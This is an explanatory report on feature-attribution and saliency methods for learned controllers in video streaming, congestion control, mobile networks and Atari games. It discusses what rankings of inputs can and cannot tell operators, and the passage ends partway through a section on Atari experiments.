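# Feature-attribution explanations for learned controllers: what a ranking of inputs shows and what operators must still work out

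## Learned controllers, their inputs and the people who run them

A learned controller is a trained model that observes the condition of a system and repeatedly chooses actions for it. It can pick the picture quality for the next few seconds of a video, or set how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Engineers traditionally write rules for these jobs by hand, and learned controllers have done better than the rules in a number of published comparisons. But the model is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its numerical weights why it made a particular choice. One response is to use feature-attribution methods, which score each of the controller's inputs for its influence on the choice and rank the inputs by score. How much this ranking helps the people who run the system is disputed.

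The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training method behind most of these controllers. The *state* is the set of input values the controller receives when it has to choose. The *action* is what it chooses. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, here usually the neural network itself. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened after an action. In each round of training, the controller (often called the "agent") receives a state and acts, then the system moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones.

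In supervised training, someone supplies a data set in which every input comes with its right answer, such as a photograph with the label "cat", and the algorithm adjusts the model to bring its output closer to that answer. Reinforcement learning does not supply right answers. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes it as learning by trial and error. The model can arrive at strategies that no human operator would have used, and its own actions help determine which states it encounters next. Single decisions are hard to judge because there is no label to compare them with and their consequences may come late. A choice that looks poor in isolation may pay off several steps later.

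### Two settings

Adaptive bitrate streaming is the first of two network tasks that recur in this literature. A server cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger file. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer, and the picture stalls if the buffer empties. The controller chooses the bitrate of the next chunk without knowing how fast the network will be while that chunk downloads.

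Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a controller for this task. Pensieve's state consists of the network throughput and download time for each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at every available bitrate, the buffer level, the bitrate of the last chunk and the number of chunks still to come. Their test video had six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, so the state contains 25 numbers and the output is a probability for each of the six bitrates.

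The reward is a quality-of-experience score (QoE), which adds up the picture quality of the chunks and subtracts penalties for stalls and changes of quality. In the simplest of the three versions that Mao and colleagues used, each chunk scores its bitrate in megabits per second and each second of stalling subtracts 4.3 points, so one second of stalling cancels the score of one chunk at the top bitrate. Another version heavily favours high-definition video. Under that reward, Pensieve requested chunks at 300 kilobits per second, the lowest bitrate available, until the buffer had grown, then jumped to 1,850 and held that level for nearly 80 seconds. One of the early choices viewed alone would not show that the low quality was temporary.

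Later controllers receive more inputs. In *PLUME*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced Gelato as a successor to Pensieve. Gelato receives a history of the buffer, past rewards and stalls, along with the sizes and picture-quality scores of the next five chunks at every bitrate. With six bitrates, the look-ahead alone would come to 60 numbers. Gelato ran for a year on Puffer, a research platform that streams live television to the public.

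The other task is congestion control. A sender shares a network link with other senders but has no direct information about the link's capacity or how many others are using it. Its only evidence is the acknowledgements that the receiver returns. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets build up in a queue, which increases delays and eventually causes the network to drop packets.

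Aurora, the controller that Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, built for this task, divides time into short intervals and sets one sending rate for each. It then computes three statistics about the interval:

- the latency gradient, which is positive when delay is rising and negative when it is falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the current average delay divided by the lowest that the connection has recorded;
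- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, and which rises above 1 when packets go missing.

The state is a history of these three statistics, so ten intervals give 30 numbers. The output is a single number, which raises the current rate if positive and lowers it if negative. With the scaling factor that Jay and colleagues chose, an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent.

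Two experiments with Aurora affect how to read a ranking of its inputs. When trained to maximize only the immediate reward, the controller never learned a useful policy, which suggests that the policy's choices make sense only over several steps. The other experiment varied the length of the history. A model with two intervals eventually did about as well as one with ten, while a model with a single interval did not catch up in the training time allowed. The comparison between successive readings evidently matters, but much of a ten-interval history is probably redundant, and a ranking has to divide the credit among those near-duplicates somehow.

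Researchers have rebuilt Aurora several times, so it also helps to check which version a given ranking describes. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) uses a history of three intervals, and therefore nine inputs. It also changes the network's activation function, because many verification tools cannot handle the original one, and inverts one ratio, dividing packets acknowledged by packets sent, so that high values are good instead of bad. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that picks from a fixed set of adjustments between halving the rate and doubling it.

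### What an operator wants to know

In this report, an operator is someone who runs, tests or repairs the system in which the controller works, and who may well not have trained the controller. Hickling and colleagues note that operators may lack the technical knowledge of how such models work, and that even engineers who understand the mathematics cannot tell from it how the model will reach a decision.

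Willinger, Gupta and colleagues write in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* that operators trust a learned model if they are comfortable giving up control to it, and report that network operators mostly have not been. The manifesto is an argument by researchers who have their own explanation tool to recommend, and it contains no survey of operators. Still, the reluctance it describes is reasonable, because a wrong decision can cost revenue or a service contract, or shut down a service on which a business depends.

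What would help depends on what the operator is asking. *Questioning the AI*, a study of how designers at work think about explanations, made this its central position: *Questioning the AI* (2020) holds that the suitability of an explanation depends on the question, and supplies a bank of questions that users put to AI systems. The bank's categories, as *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists them, include "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that", the last of which asks what would have to differ for the model to give some other output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) then pairs the categories with methods that can address them. For someone in charge of a learned controller, four questions are especially pressing:

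- Which inputs mattered?
- Why this action and not another?
- Is this behaviour intended?
- What should we change?

A ranking of inputs directly shows only which inputs mattered. It may help answer the other questions, but each of them also requires information from another source.

Suppose a video player picks a bitrate of 750 kilobits per second after one slow download, when the operator expected 1,200. A ranking of inputs for the chosen bitrate may well put the latest throughput reading first, but that reading could have counted just as strongly in favour of 1,200. To find the input that separated the two options, the operator also needs a ranking for 1,200 or for the difference between the two bitrates' scores.

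Intent is harder to judge because the standard lies outside the model. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) describes a clear case in which Aurora lowers its sending rate even though network conditions are nearly perfect. To find instances, the researchers first had to define "nearly perfect", and they chose very low latency together with a sending ratio below 1.2 in all ten intervals of the history. A ranking might show that the latest latency gradient drove the cut, but it would look the same whether the cut was a fault or sensible caution. Only a person with a view of what the controller should do can tell which it was. A high reward does not settle the question either, because the reward is itself a designer's rough statement of what people want.

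To fix a controller, an operator could, for example, change the reward, the training data, the inputs or the network's design, or add a hand-written rule that takes over in some situations. Patel and colleagues improved Gelato by changing its training data. On Puffer, slow connections made up less than 20 per cent of the recorded sessions, and only 4 per cent of those slow sessions had any stalls, so a controller in training seldom met the conditions in which it could do most harm. Recordings of network conditions carry no labels, so the researchers could not simply draw more examples from a rare labelled class, as one would in supervised training. Instead, they sorted the recordings into clusters and sampled the rare clusters more often. Gelato trained on randomly drawn sessions had 45 per cent fewer stalls than CausalSim, an earlier controller on the platform; the version trained on the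 rebalanced sessions had 75 per cent fewer. Both versions used the same inputs, and a list of influential inputs for any single decision seems unlikely to have led an operator to change the training data in this way.

### Rankings, stand-ins and the complaint against them

Feature attribution gives each feature (a low-level input value) a score for its influence on an output. Sorting the scores produces the ranking. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a saliency map that highlights the influential pixels. For numerical inputs, Hickling and colleagues name LIME and SHAP as the most frequently used methods. The formula behind each method affects what a high rank means.

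An explanation can be local, covering one decision such as the bitrate of one chunk, or global, covering the controller's behaviour as a whole. Local methods typically make small changes to the input, record how the output changes and fit a simple model to the results. A common way to get a global explanation is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the controller and that people read in its place. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input values.

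Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the controller's on a given set of states. If the two agree on the bitrate in 950 of 1,000 states, fidelity is 95 per cent. The figure depends on which states are tested, because a surrogate can agree with the controller on ordinary traffic and diverge in the rare conditions that worry the operator. Even when the outputs match, the reasons for them may differ. A faithful surrogate may also be too large to read, so Trustee, the tool that Willinger and colleagues recommend, balances fidelity against the size of the tree and the robustness of its rules.

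In *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that feature-attribution methods leave too much to the operator. They grant that insights into the top features "can help reveal an important aspect of the controller", but object that such insights force operators to work with low-level features, "requiring extensive manual analysis and interpretation". They give two reasons. First, engineers designed the feature set for a learning algorithm, so an operator has to learn its intricacies before an entry such as "chunk size, one step ago" means much. Second, the conditions operators think about seldom correspond to one feature. Pensieve's state, for example, has eight throughput readings but no feature for volatility, so an operator who wants to know whether volatile throughput drove a choice has to work it out from the scores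 of readings taken at several moments.

The argument is persuasive in principle, but the evidence in the 2024 paper is thin. Its operator is hypothetical, and nobody timed or counted the manual work. The main evidence is a large decision tree that imitates Gelato. The tree is a surrogate, not a ranking of inputs, and the paper extends its verdict to LIME and SHAP without trying either on the same decision. Patel and colleagues propose explanations in named concepts instead, such as "volatile network throughput". Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst object in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* that this approach assumes a predefined list of concepts captures the model's reasoning completely and offers no way to verify that.

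Researchers also disagree about whether manual analysis is a defect. Willinger and colleagues regard it as part of a sensible division of labour, in which machines search the data for patterns and people who know networks judge whether the patterns mean anything. If they are right, people will have to do some interpretation whatever form the explanation takes, so critics of rankings have to show that people who start from a ranking need more work to find a fault, or miss more faults, than people who start from something else.

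## How inputs are ranked and what a rank implies

Every attribution method explains a single number. Pensieve outputs six bitrate probabilities, so someone must first pick one, such as the probability for 750 kilobits per second. This number is f(x), where x is the state and xᵢ is its i-th input. The methods differ in how they vary the inputs and how they turn the resulting changes in f into scores. Because they measure different things, two methods can rank the same inputs differently even if both are implemented correctly.

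### Four ways to score an input

Gradient saliency is the cheapest of the common methods. Its score is the slope of f at the current state:

score of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The gradient score for input i is the rate at which f changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training software already computes gradients, so one forward and one backward pass through the network scores every input, whether there are 25 or 25,000. The sign of a score shows the direction of the effect, but rankings usually sort by absolute value alone.

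The slope describes only the effect of very small changes. If the controller already gives one bitrate a probability of almost 1, a small change to any input barely changes that probability, so all the slopes are close to zero, even though a large drop in throughput might change the choice. The slope also depends on the input's units. It is a thousand times smaller for a buffer measured in milliseconds than for the same buffer measured in seconds, so the inputs need a common scale before anyone ranks them.

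Integrated Gradients, a variant that takes in larger changes, averages the slope along a straight line from a reference state b, the baseline, to the current state:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) approximated this average with 20 steps, so an explanation takes about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

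Perturbation saliency replaces one input at a time with a substitute value and scores it by the size of the change in the output:

score of input i = |f(x) − f(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ)|

Scoring n inputs by replacing them one at a time takes n + 1 runs of the controller, or 26 for Pensieve, and requires no access to the network's weights. With images, researchers usually blur or mask a patch instead of a single pixel, and experiments on Atari games have tested how useful the resulting maps are. The method can understate the importance of redundant inputs. Suppose a controller responds to the higher of two throughput readings, and both readings are 4. Replacing either one with 2.5 leaves the higher reading at 4, so both score zero, even though replacing both together would change the output.

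LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a linear model to the controller's behaviour near x. The procedure draws sample states z around x, runs the controller on each, weights each sample by its closeness to x, and finds the coefficients w that minimize

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]² + λ × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

where π(z) is the closeness weight and λ sets a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the scores. The cost is one run of the controller per sample, plus a small regression; Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 samples. Someone has to choose how far from x to sample, and this matters if the controller changes its behaviour abruptly nearby, because a single line then fits neither side well. The samples are also random, so a second run may reverse the order of two inputs with similar scores.

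Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(C) be the expected output when the controller has only the inputs in the subset C. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

with the sum running over every subset C that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in output when input i joins the subset. The factorials weight the subsets so that φᵢ comes out as the average change over all orders in which the inputs could join.

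Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the fullest treatment of Shapley values for learned controllers in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, which extends their 2023 conference paper. They illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats, in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. Any two parties can pass a motion together, but none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C holds only two seats.

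Part of the appeal is that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies the same four conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted mix of two policies are the same weighted mix of their scores.
- Symmetry: two inputs that contribute equally to every subset get the same score.
- Nullity: an input that contributes nothing to any subset gets zero.

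Exact computation requires evaluating every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Pensieve's 25 inputs have about 33.6 million subsets, and Aurora's 30 have over a billion. Computing each v(C) also requires averaging over the states that could fill in the missing inputs. Beechey and colleagues say exact computation is feasible only up to around the size of their Minesweeper example, which has 16 inputs and about 175,000 states.

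In practice, people estimate the scores by sampling. One way is to add the inputs one by one in a random order, record how much each changes the output, and average over many orders. SHAP, the Python package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also offers a "kernel" method, which samples subsets and estimates all the scores at once by weighted least squares. The regression resembles LIME's, but the weights depend on subset size rather than on a sample's closeness to x. For tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sampled subsets and 100 background examples to fill in the missing inputs, or 50,000 model evaluations per explanation.

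That is a lot of computation for a controller that acts every few milliseconds or seconds, and Hickling and colleagues note that explanations have to reach users promptly when a model decides at every time step. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, move the computation into a training phase. They train one network to estimate v(C) for any subset and another to output the Shapley values, so explaining a new state then takes a single pass. They tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough to compute exact values for comparison, with 8 inputs and 53 states, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01.

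Beechey and Şimşek also trained the method on versions of the game with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states, and the number of training updates hardly grew. Pensieve's and Aurora's states fall within this range of sizes, which is encouraging. But nobody can compute the exact values for games that large, and they point out that their training loss does not measure how close the estimates are to those values. Throughput and delay also vary continuously, and Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a remaining difficulty because recorded experience covers such states only thinly. Retraining the controller can also make the explanations less accurate. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates per policy update, their errors jumped as the policy improved, but with ten or more the errors stayed fairly low.

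### The action, the prediction and the performance

In reinforcement learning, an attribution method could explain at least three numbers, and they give different rankings. The first is the probability of an action, which describes how the controller behaves. The second is the predicted value, an estimate of the total reward still to come, which many training algorithms compute with a second network called the critic. The third is performance, the total reward the controller can actually expect to collect. To attribute performance at a given state, Beechey and colleagues suppose that the controller loses some of its inputs in that state only, acts as well as it can on the rest, and has full information everywhere else. An input's score reflects how much expected reward the controller loses without that input.

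The running example is a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and at the second it points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving. Both roads out of the first junction lead to the goal and are equally long, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. A missing input is filled in with values from the states the vehicle normally visits.

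| What the scores explain | With no inputs | With both inputs | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction: predicted reward | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First junction: achieved reward | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: predicted reward | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
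| Second junction: achieved reward | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the achieved reward, since the other road is just as good. The predicted reward still depends on the sign, because a sign reading "right, 10 miles" appears only when the goal is farther away. An operator needs the scores for the action to learn why the vehicle turned right, and the scores for achieved reward to judge how much a broken sign would reduce the reward.

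Several earlier studies ran SHAP on a value function, and readers can easily mistake the result for an explanation of the controller's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues show the problem in a game of noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Every position leads to a draw, so the predicted value is zero everywhere and each square scores zero, even when the agent must immediately block a line or lose. When they attribute achieved performance instead, the opponent's two marks on the threatened line get the highest scores. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes its scores from the critic, so its rankings also concern predicted value.

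Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's score for an action, averaged over all the states that the controller visits, is always zero. The scores measure departures from average behaviour, and these cancel out over the visited states. In the road-sign example, direction scores +0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 for the same action at the second. Charts of overall importance therefore tend to average the absolute scores, which hides whether each effect was positive or negative. Scores for achieved performance have a proper global version, which withholds inputs in all states at once. However, *BXRL* (2026) notes that the 2023 paper that introduced this version validated it only on problems small enough to list every state, and not on neural-network policies.

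A score of zero can also mean only that the controller's output did not vary. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applied SHAP to three controllers for the game Ms. Pac-Man. One of them took the same action throughout the recorded play, and its scores were negligible for every input. Those scores are correct, because removing inputs did not change the action and so left no difference to divide among them. The same is true of an action that a controller never takes. Its probability stays near zero whichever inputs are missing, so no input can rank high as the reason the controller never takes it.

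### One ranking, two rules

Even with the right output chosen, a ranking may fit more than one rule. Suppose a controller has two inputs, the latest throughput reading a and the previous reading b. It might have learned f = |a − b|, which reacts to fluctuation in either direction, or g = a − b, which reacts to a rise. Let a = 4 and b = 1, with a baseline of 2.5 for both inputs.

| Actual readings used | Output of the fluctuation rule | Output of the rise rule |
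|---|---|---|
| Neither (2.5 and 2.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Latest only (4 and 2.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Previous only (2.5 and 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both (4 and 1) | 3 | 3 |

Under either rule, adding the latest reading raises the output by 1.5 whether it is added first or second, and so does adding the previous reading, so all the Shapley values are 1.5. The other methods don't distinguish the two rules either. The slopes are +1 for a and −1 for b under both rules, single-input perturbation gives 1.5 for each input under both, and LIME fits the same line to both as long as its samples stay where a is greater than b.

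If the readings are swapped, so that a = 1 and b = 4, the fluctuation rule still outputs 3 but the rise rule outputs −3. An operator would certainly want to know that the first controller responds to a falling connection as it does to a rising one, while the second reverses its response. The Shapley values are now 1.5 for each input under the fluctuation rule and −1.5 for each under the rise rule. The signs distinguish the rules, but ranking the inputs by size still gives a tie under both. Patel and colleagues complained that operators have to work out for themselves whether volatility drove a choice. On this evidence, operators sometimes can't, at least from the scores at a single state.

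The sign is also easy to misread. A positive Shapley value means that the input's actual reading pushed the output up relative to the baseline, not that raising the input would raise the output. In the original state, b scores +1.5 because its reading is low, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 3 to 2 under both rules.

People can also build a plausible account on the wrong scores. Beechey and colleagues report that their 2023 paper accidentally swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates in a taxi example. They say the discussion was not entirely wrong but focused on a few of the interactions that a Shapley value averages over. If the people who developed the method can make this mistake on a toy problem, an operator with 25 inputs probably needs a way to check an interpretation other than whether it sounds right.

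### Filling in the missing inputs

The scores depend on the baseline, which is 2.5 in the example. With a baseline of 0 for both readings, the fluctuation rule gives a score of 3 to the latest reading and 0 to the previous one, while the rise rule gives 4 and −1. The tie disappears, and under the fluctuation rule the previous reading now appears irrelevant, although the rule uses it. Zero is also hardly a neutral value for throughput, since it describes a dead connection.

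SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with a set of background examples and averages over them. The operator must then choose which examples to include. Slow connections are rare on Puffer, so a random background sample would be mostly faster ones, and an explanation of a low bitrate would largely compare a slow connection with fast ones. To learn why the controller chose a lower bitrate than it does on other slow connections, an operator should use a background of slow sessions.

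Correlated inputs also raise the question of whether the substitute for a missing reading should depend on the remaining readings. Suppose a controller outputs the latest throughput reading unchanged and uses no other input. The connection is steady, so the latest and previous readings are always equal. Both are 1 half the time and 4 the other half. In the current state, both are 4.

The *marginal* approach draws the missing reading from its overall distribution, regardless of the known one. It gives the latest reading a score of 1.5 and the previous reading 0, which matches what the controller uses. But it has to run the controller on states that never occur, such as "latest 4, previous 1". The *conditional* approach draws the missing reading only from states that agree with the known one. If the previous reading was 4, the latest must be 4 too, so either reading is enough to predict the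 output. Each scores 0.75, including the previous reading, which the controller ignores.

Researchers disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional approach is better. Defenders of the marginal approach argue that an input the model does not use should score zero. Beechey and colleagues, who mainly use the conditional approach, reply that trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, so this guarantee matters less than it seems. They add that a controller's output in a state that cannot arise has no clear interpretation. For an operator, I would base the choice on the question being asked, because the marginal score is closer to what the network computes and the conditional score is closer to what information the input carries.

 

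Impossible states can arise with real controllers. In Pensieve's state, a chunk's throughput multiplied by its download time gives its size, so replacing only the download time may describe a chunk that is not on the server. The SHAP package, as Beechey and colleagues describe it, fills in inputs the marginal way, which does nothing to prevent such states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the conditional method and weights the possible replacements by how often the policy visits them. With 25 continuous inputs, however, hardly any two recorded states will match exactly on even a few readings. Someone then has to train another model to estimate the missing values, and its errors carry over into the scores.

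Correlated inputs also split credit between them. Suppose throughput as a whole contributes 1.6 to an output and the buffer contributes 0.5. If eight throughput readings are near-copies, the conditional approach gives each about 0.2, and the buffer tops the ranking. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single inputs fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. Grouping would put throughput back on top in this example. It would not help with the two rules above, because a and b as a group score 3 under both, and the group score hides the comparison between the readings.

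### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) prove that cases like the two-rule example are unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear, a large class that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

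The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input varies within some range around its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with throughput in that range or that it falls, and sees only the scores. Two conditions apply:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range in question.
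- The set of models under consideration is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Specificity is the rate of correct answers when one hypothesis holds, and sensitivity is the rate when the other holds. By the theorem, if both rates are taken for the worst model in the set, specificity can be no higher than 1 minus sensitivity, a limit that random guessing also reaches.

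With a single input, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x can shift that average, and therefore the score, without changing the behaviour near x. With a suitable change, any score can accompany any local behaviour. So a positive score does not establish that raising the input raises the output, nor does a zero score establish that the output is insensitive to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

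Real training might rarely produce the models that make up the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, which makes sense because the questions were about behaviour near x. On images, every method was close to guessing.

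None of these models was a learned controller, so the experimental results may not carry over. The theorem does apply to networks with continuous inputs such as throughput and delay. It does not address what a user could learn by comparing scores across several states, or by knowing more about the model than that it is a neural network.

Their own answer to the problem is to define the task precisely and then run the model repeatedly on inputs that bear on it. To find out whether an output is sensitive to an input, one can sample values of that input and look at the outputs. If the output changes at most L times as fast as the input, the chance that n random queries detect a change of size ε within a range δ is

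1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test raises no false alarms. With L = 1, a range of 5 per cent and a change of 1 per cent, five queries give a detection rate of 92 per cent for a single input. The cost grows exponentially when inputs vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

An operator who asks specifically whether the controller treats a fall like a rise can tell the two rules apart by swapping the two readings and running the controller once more. An output of 3 points to the fluctuation rule, and −3 points to the rise rule. On a real Pensieve state, the operator would have to move the download times along with the throughput readings, or the input would describe an impossible history. The ranking may still help the operator decide which readings to swap.

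### When an encoder comes before the policy

All of this assumes that the scored inputs are quantities an operator would recognize. Some controllers first compress their measurements, and the ranking may then cover the compressed values instead. This problem motivated *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023), a system for explaining controllers in mobile networks. It is designed for Open RAN, where software from different suppliers manages base stations through open interfaces. The paper studies a learned controller that divides a base station's radio capacity among three kinds of traffic: mobile broadband, communication between machines, and traffic that needs very low delay. For each kind, the controller chooses a share of the capacity and one of three scheduling methods.

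The system collects ten successive measurements of three indicators (bitrate, packets sent and buffer size) for each of three kinds of traffic, or 90 numbers. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress data into a few numbers that preserve most of the information, reduces these to nine. The policy receives only those nine, so when Fiandrino and colleagues applied SHAP to the policy, SHAP ranked the autoencoder's outputs. They state in their slides that the result does not show the relevance of the measured inputs. An operator might learn that the fourth compressed value mattered most, but that value has no name and may mix several measurements. They also state there that SHAP requires an extremely large amount of computation for controllers of this type.

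Qian and colleagues similarly apply SHAP to encoded features in *ReShap*, though they do not present this as a problem. Their encoder reduces four game frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, to 16 features. A high SHAP score for one of these features does not identify a ghost or a pellet on the screen.

An engineer with access to both the encoder and the policy could attribute the action directly to the 90 measurements, because the two networks together are also a function from measurements to an action. Computing gradients through both networks would take little extra computation. Exact Shapley values would require about 10²⁷ subsets instead of 512, so the engineer would have to estimate them by sampling. The problem with correlated inputs would also return, because the measurements include ten successive readings of each indicator.

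*EXPLORA*, by Fiandrino and colleagues, instead builds a graph of the actions the controller has taken. Each node is an action, stored with the network conditions that followed it, and links connect each action to the next. An operator can use these transitions to see, for example, what tends to happen to throughput when the controller keeps its scheduling method and changes only the shares. The system can also look up past actions with better results and substitute one before the controller's choice takes effect. In tests on a network emulator, this raised the median bitrate by 4 per cent and the bitrate in the tail of the distribution by 10 per cent. However, the graph does not identify which of the 90 measurements led the controller to choose an action.

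## Atari agents: testing saliency maps by changing the game

An agent trained to play an Atari 2600 game receives the screen as pixels and chooses joystick moves. Researchers can check their interpretation of a saliency map by moving or recolouring a highlighted object in the game and seeing whether the agent plays differently.

### What the first maps appeared to show

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps by perturbation, blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. They made one map for the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, and another for the critic, which predicts future reward. They then watched the maps as videos and noted what stood out.

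In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and scores quickly against the top rows. Greydanus and colleagues expected likely tunnel sites to light up early on the saliency map and stay lit. Instead, the critic's map was fairly inactive at first. Then the far left of the wall lit up within 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70. They concluded that the agent switches abruptly into a "tunneling mode".

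The researchers' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers then inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent.

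Both conclusions are interpretations of the regions the maps highlighted. Greydanus and colleagues had firmer evidence from an experiment in which they knew the right answer in advance. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding a strong expert agent's most likely move, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. After 3 million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The two groups' maps differed clearly in all three games. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent, and the share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent once the maps were added.

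This is a success for saliency maps, since neither the scores nor the play had revealed the fault. It was also an easy case. The hints were separate from the rest of the game and carried only one kind of information, so a highlight there had one plausible meaning, unlike a highlight on a brick wall, which could mean many things.

### Turning a highlight into a claim that can fail

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they considered, 11 used the maps as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. Eight came from Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about tunnelling, and none of those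 eight had a follow-up experiment.

Researchers did test some claims. For example, they suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent carried on without eating it. It is hard to think of an experiment that would disprove some other claims, such as one paper's claim that a submarine agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

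Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend that explanations follow a fixed form, stating which objects are salient, what specifically the agent has learned about them, and what specific behaviour results. For Breakout, the explanation would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. This can be tested by sliding the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the explanation is correct, the highlight should move with the tunnel.

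How the wall is moved also matters. Blurring a patch of the screen changes the picture without changing the game, and may produce a screen the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal state (the positions of its objects, the score) and let the game draw the new screen. They also warn against "fat-hand" changes, which alter other things along with the one being tested, as closing the tunnel while moving the bricks would.

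The original games are hard to change because the standard emulator exposes only the screen image or 1,024 bits of memory. *ToyBox* (2018) introduced rewritten versions of Atari games for testing agents, and Atrey and colleagues used them in their experiments.

### Results in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two games and used three types of saliency map. Jacobian maps use the gradient, and perturbation maps use the blur described above. Object maps show how the predicted value of the actions changes when a whole object is covered with the background colour.

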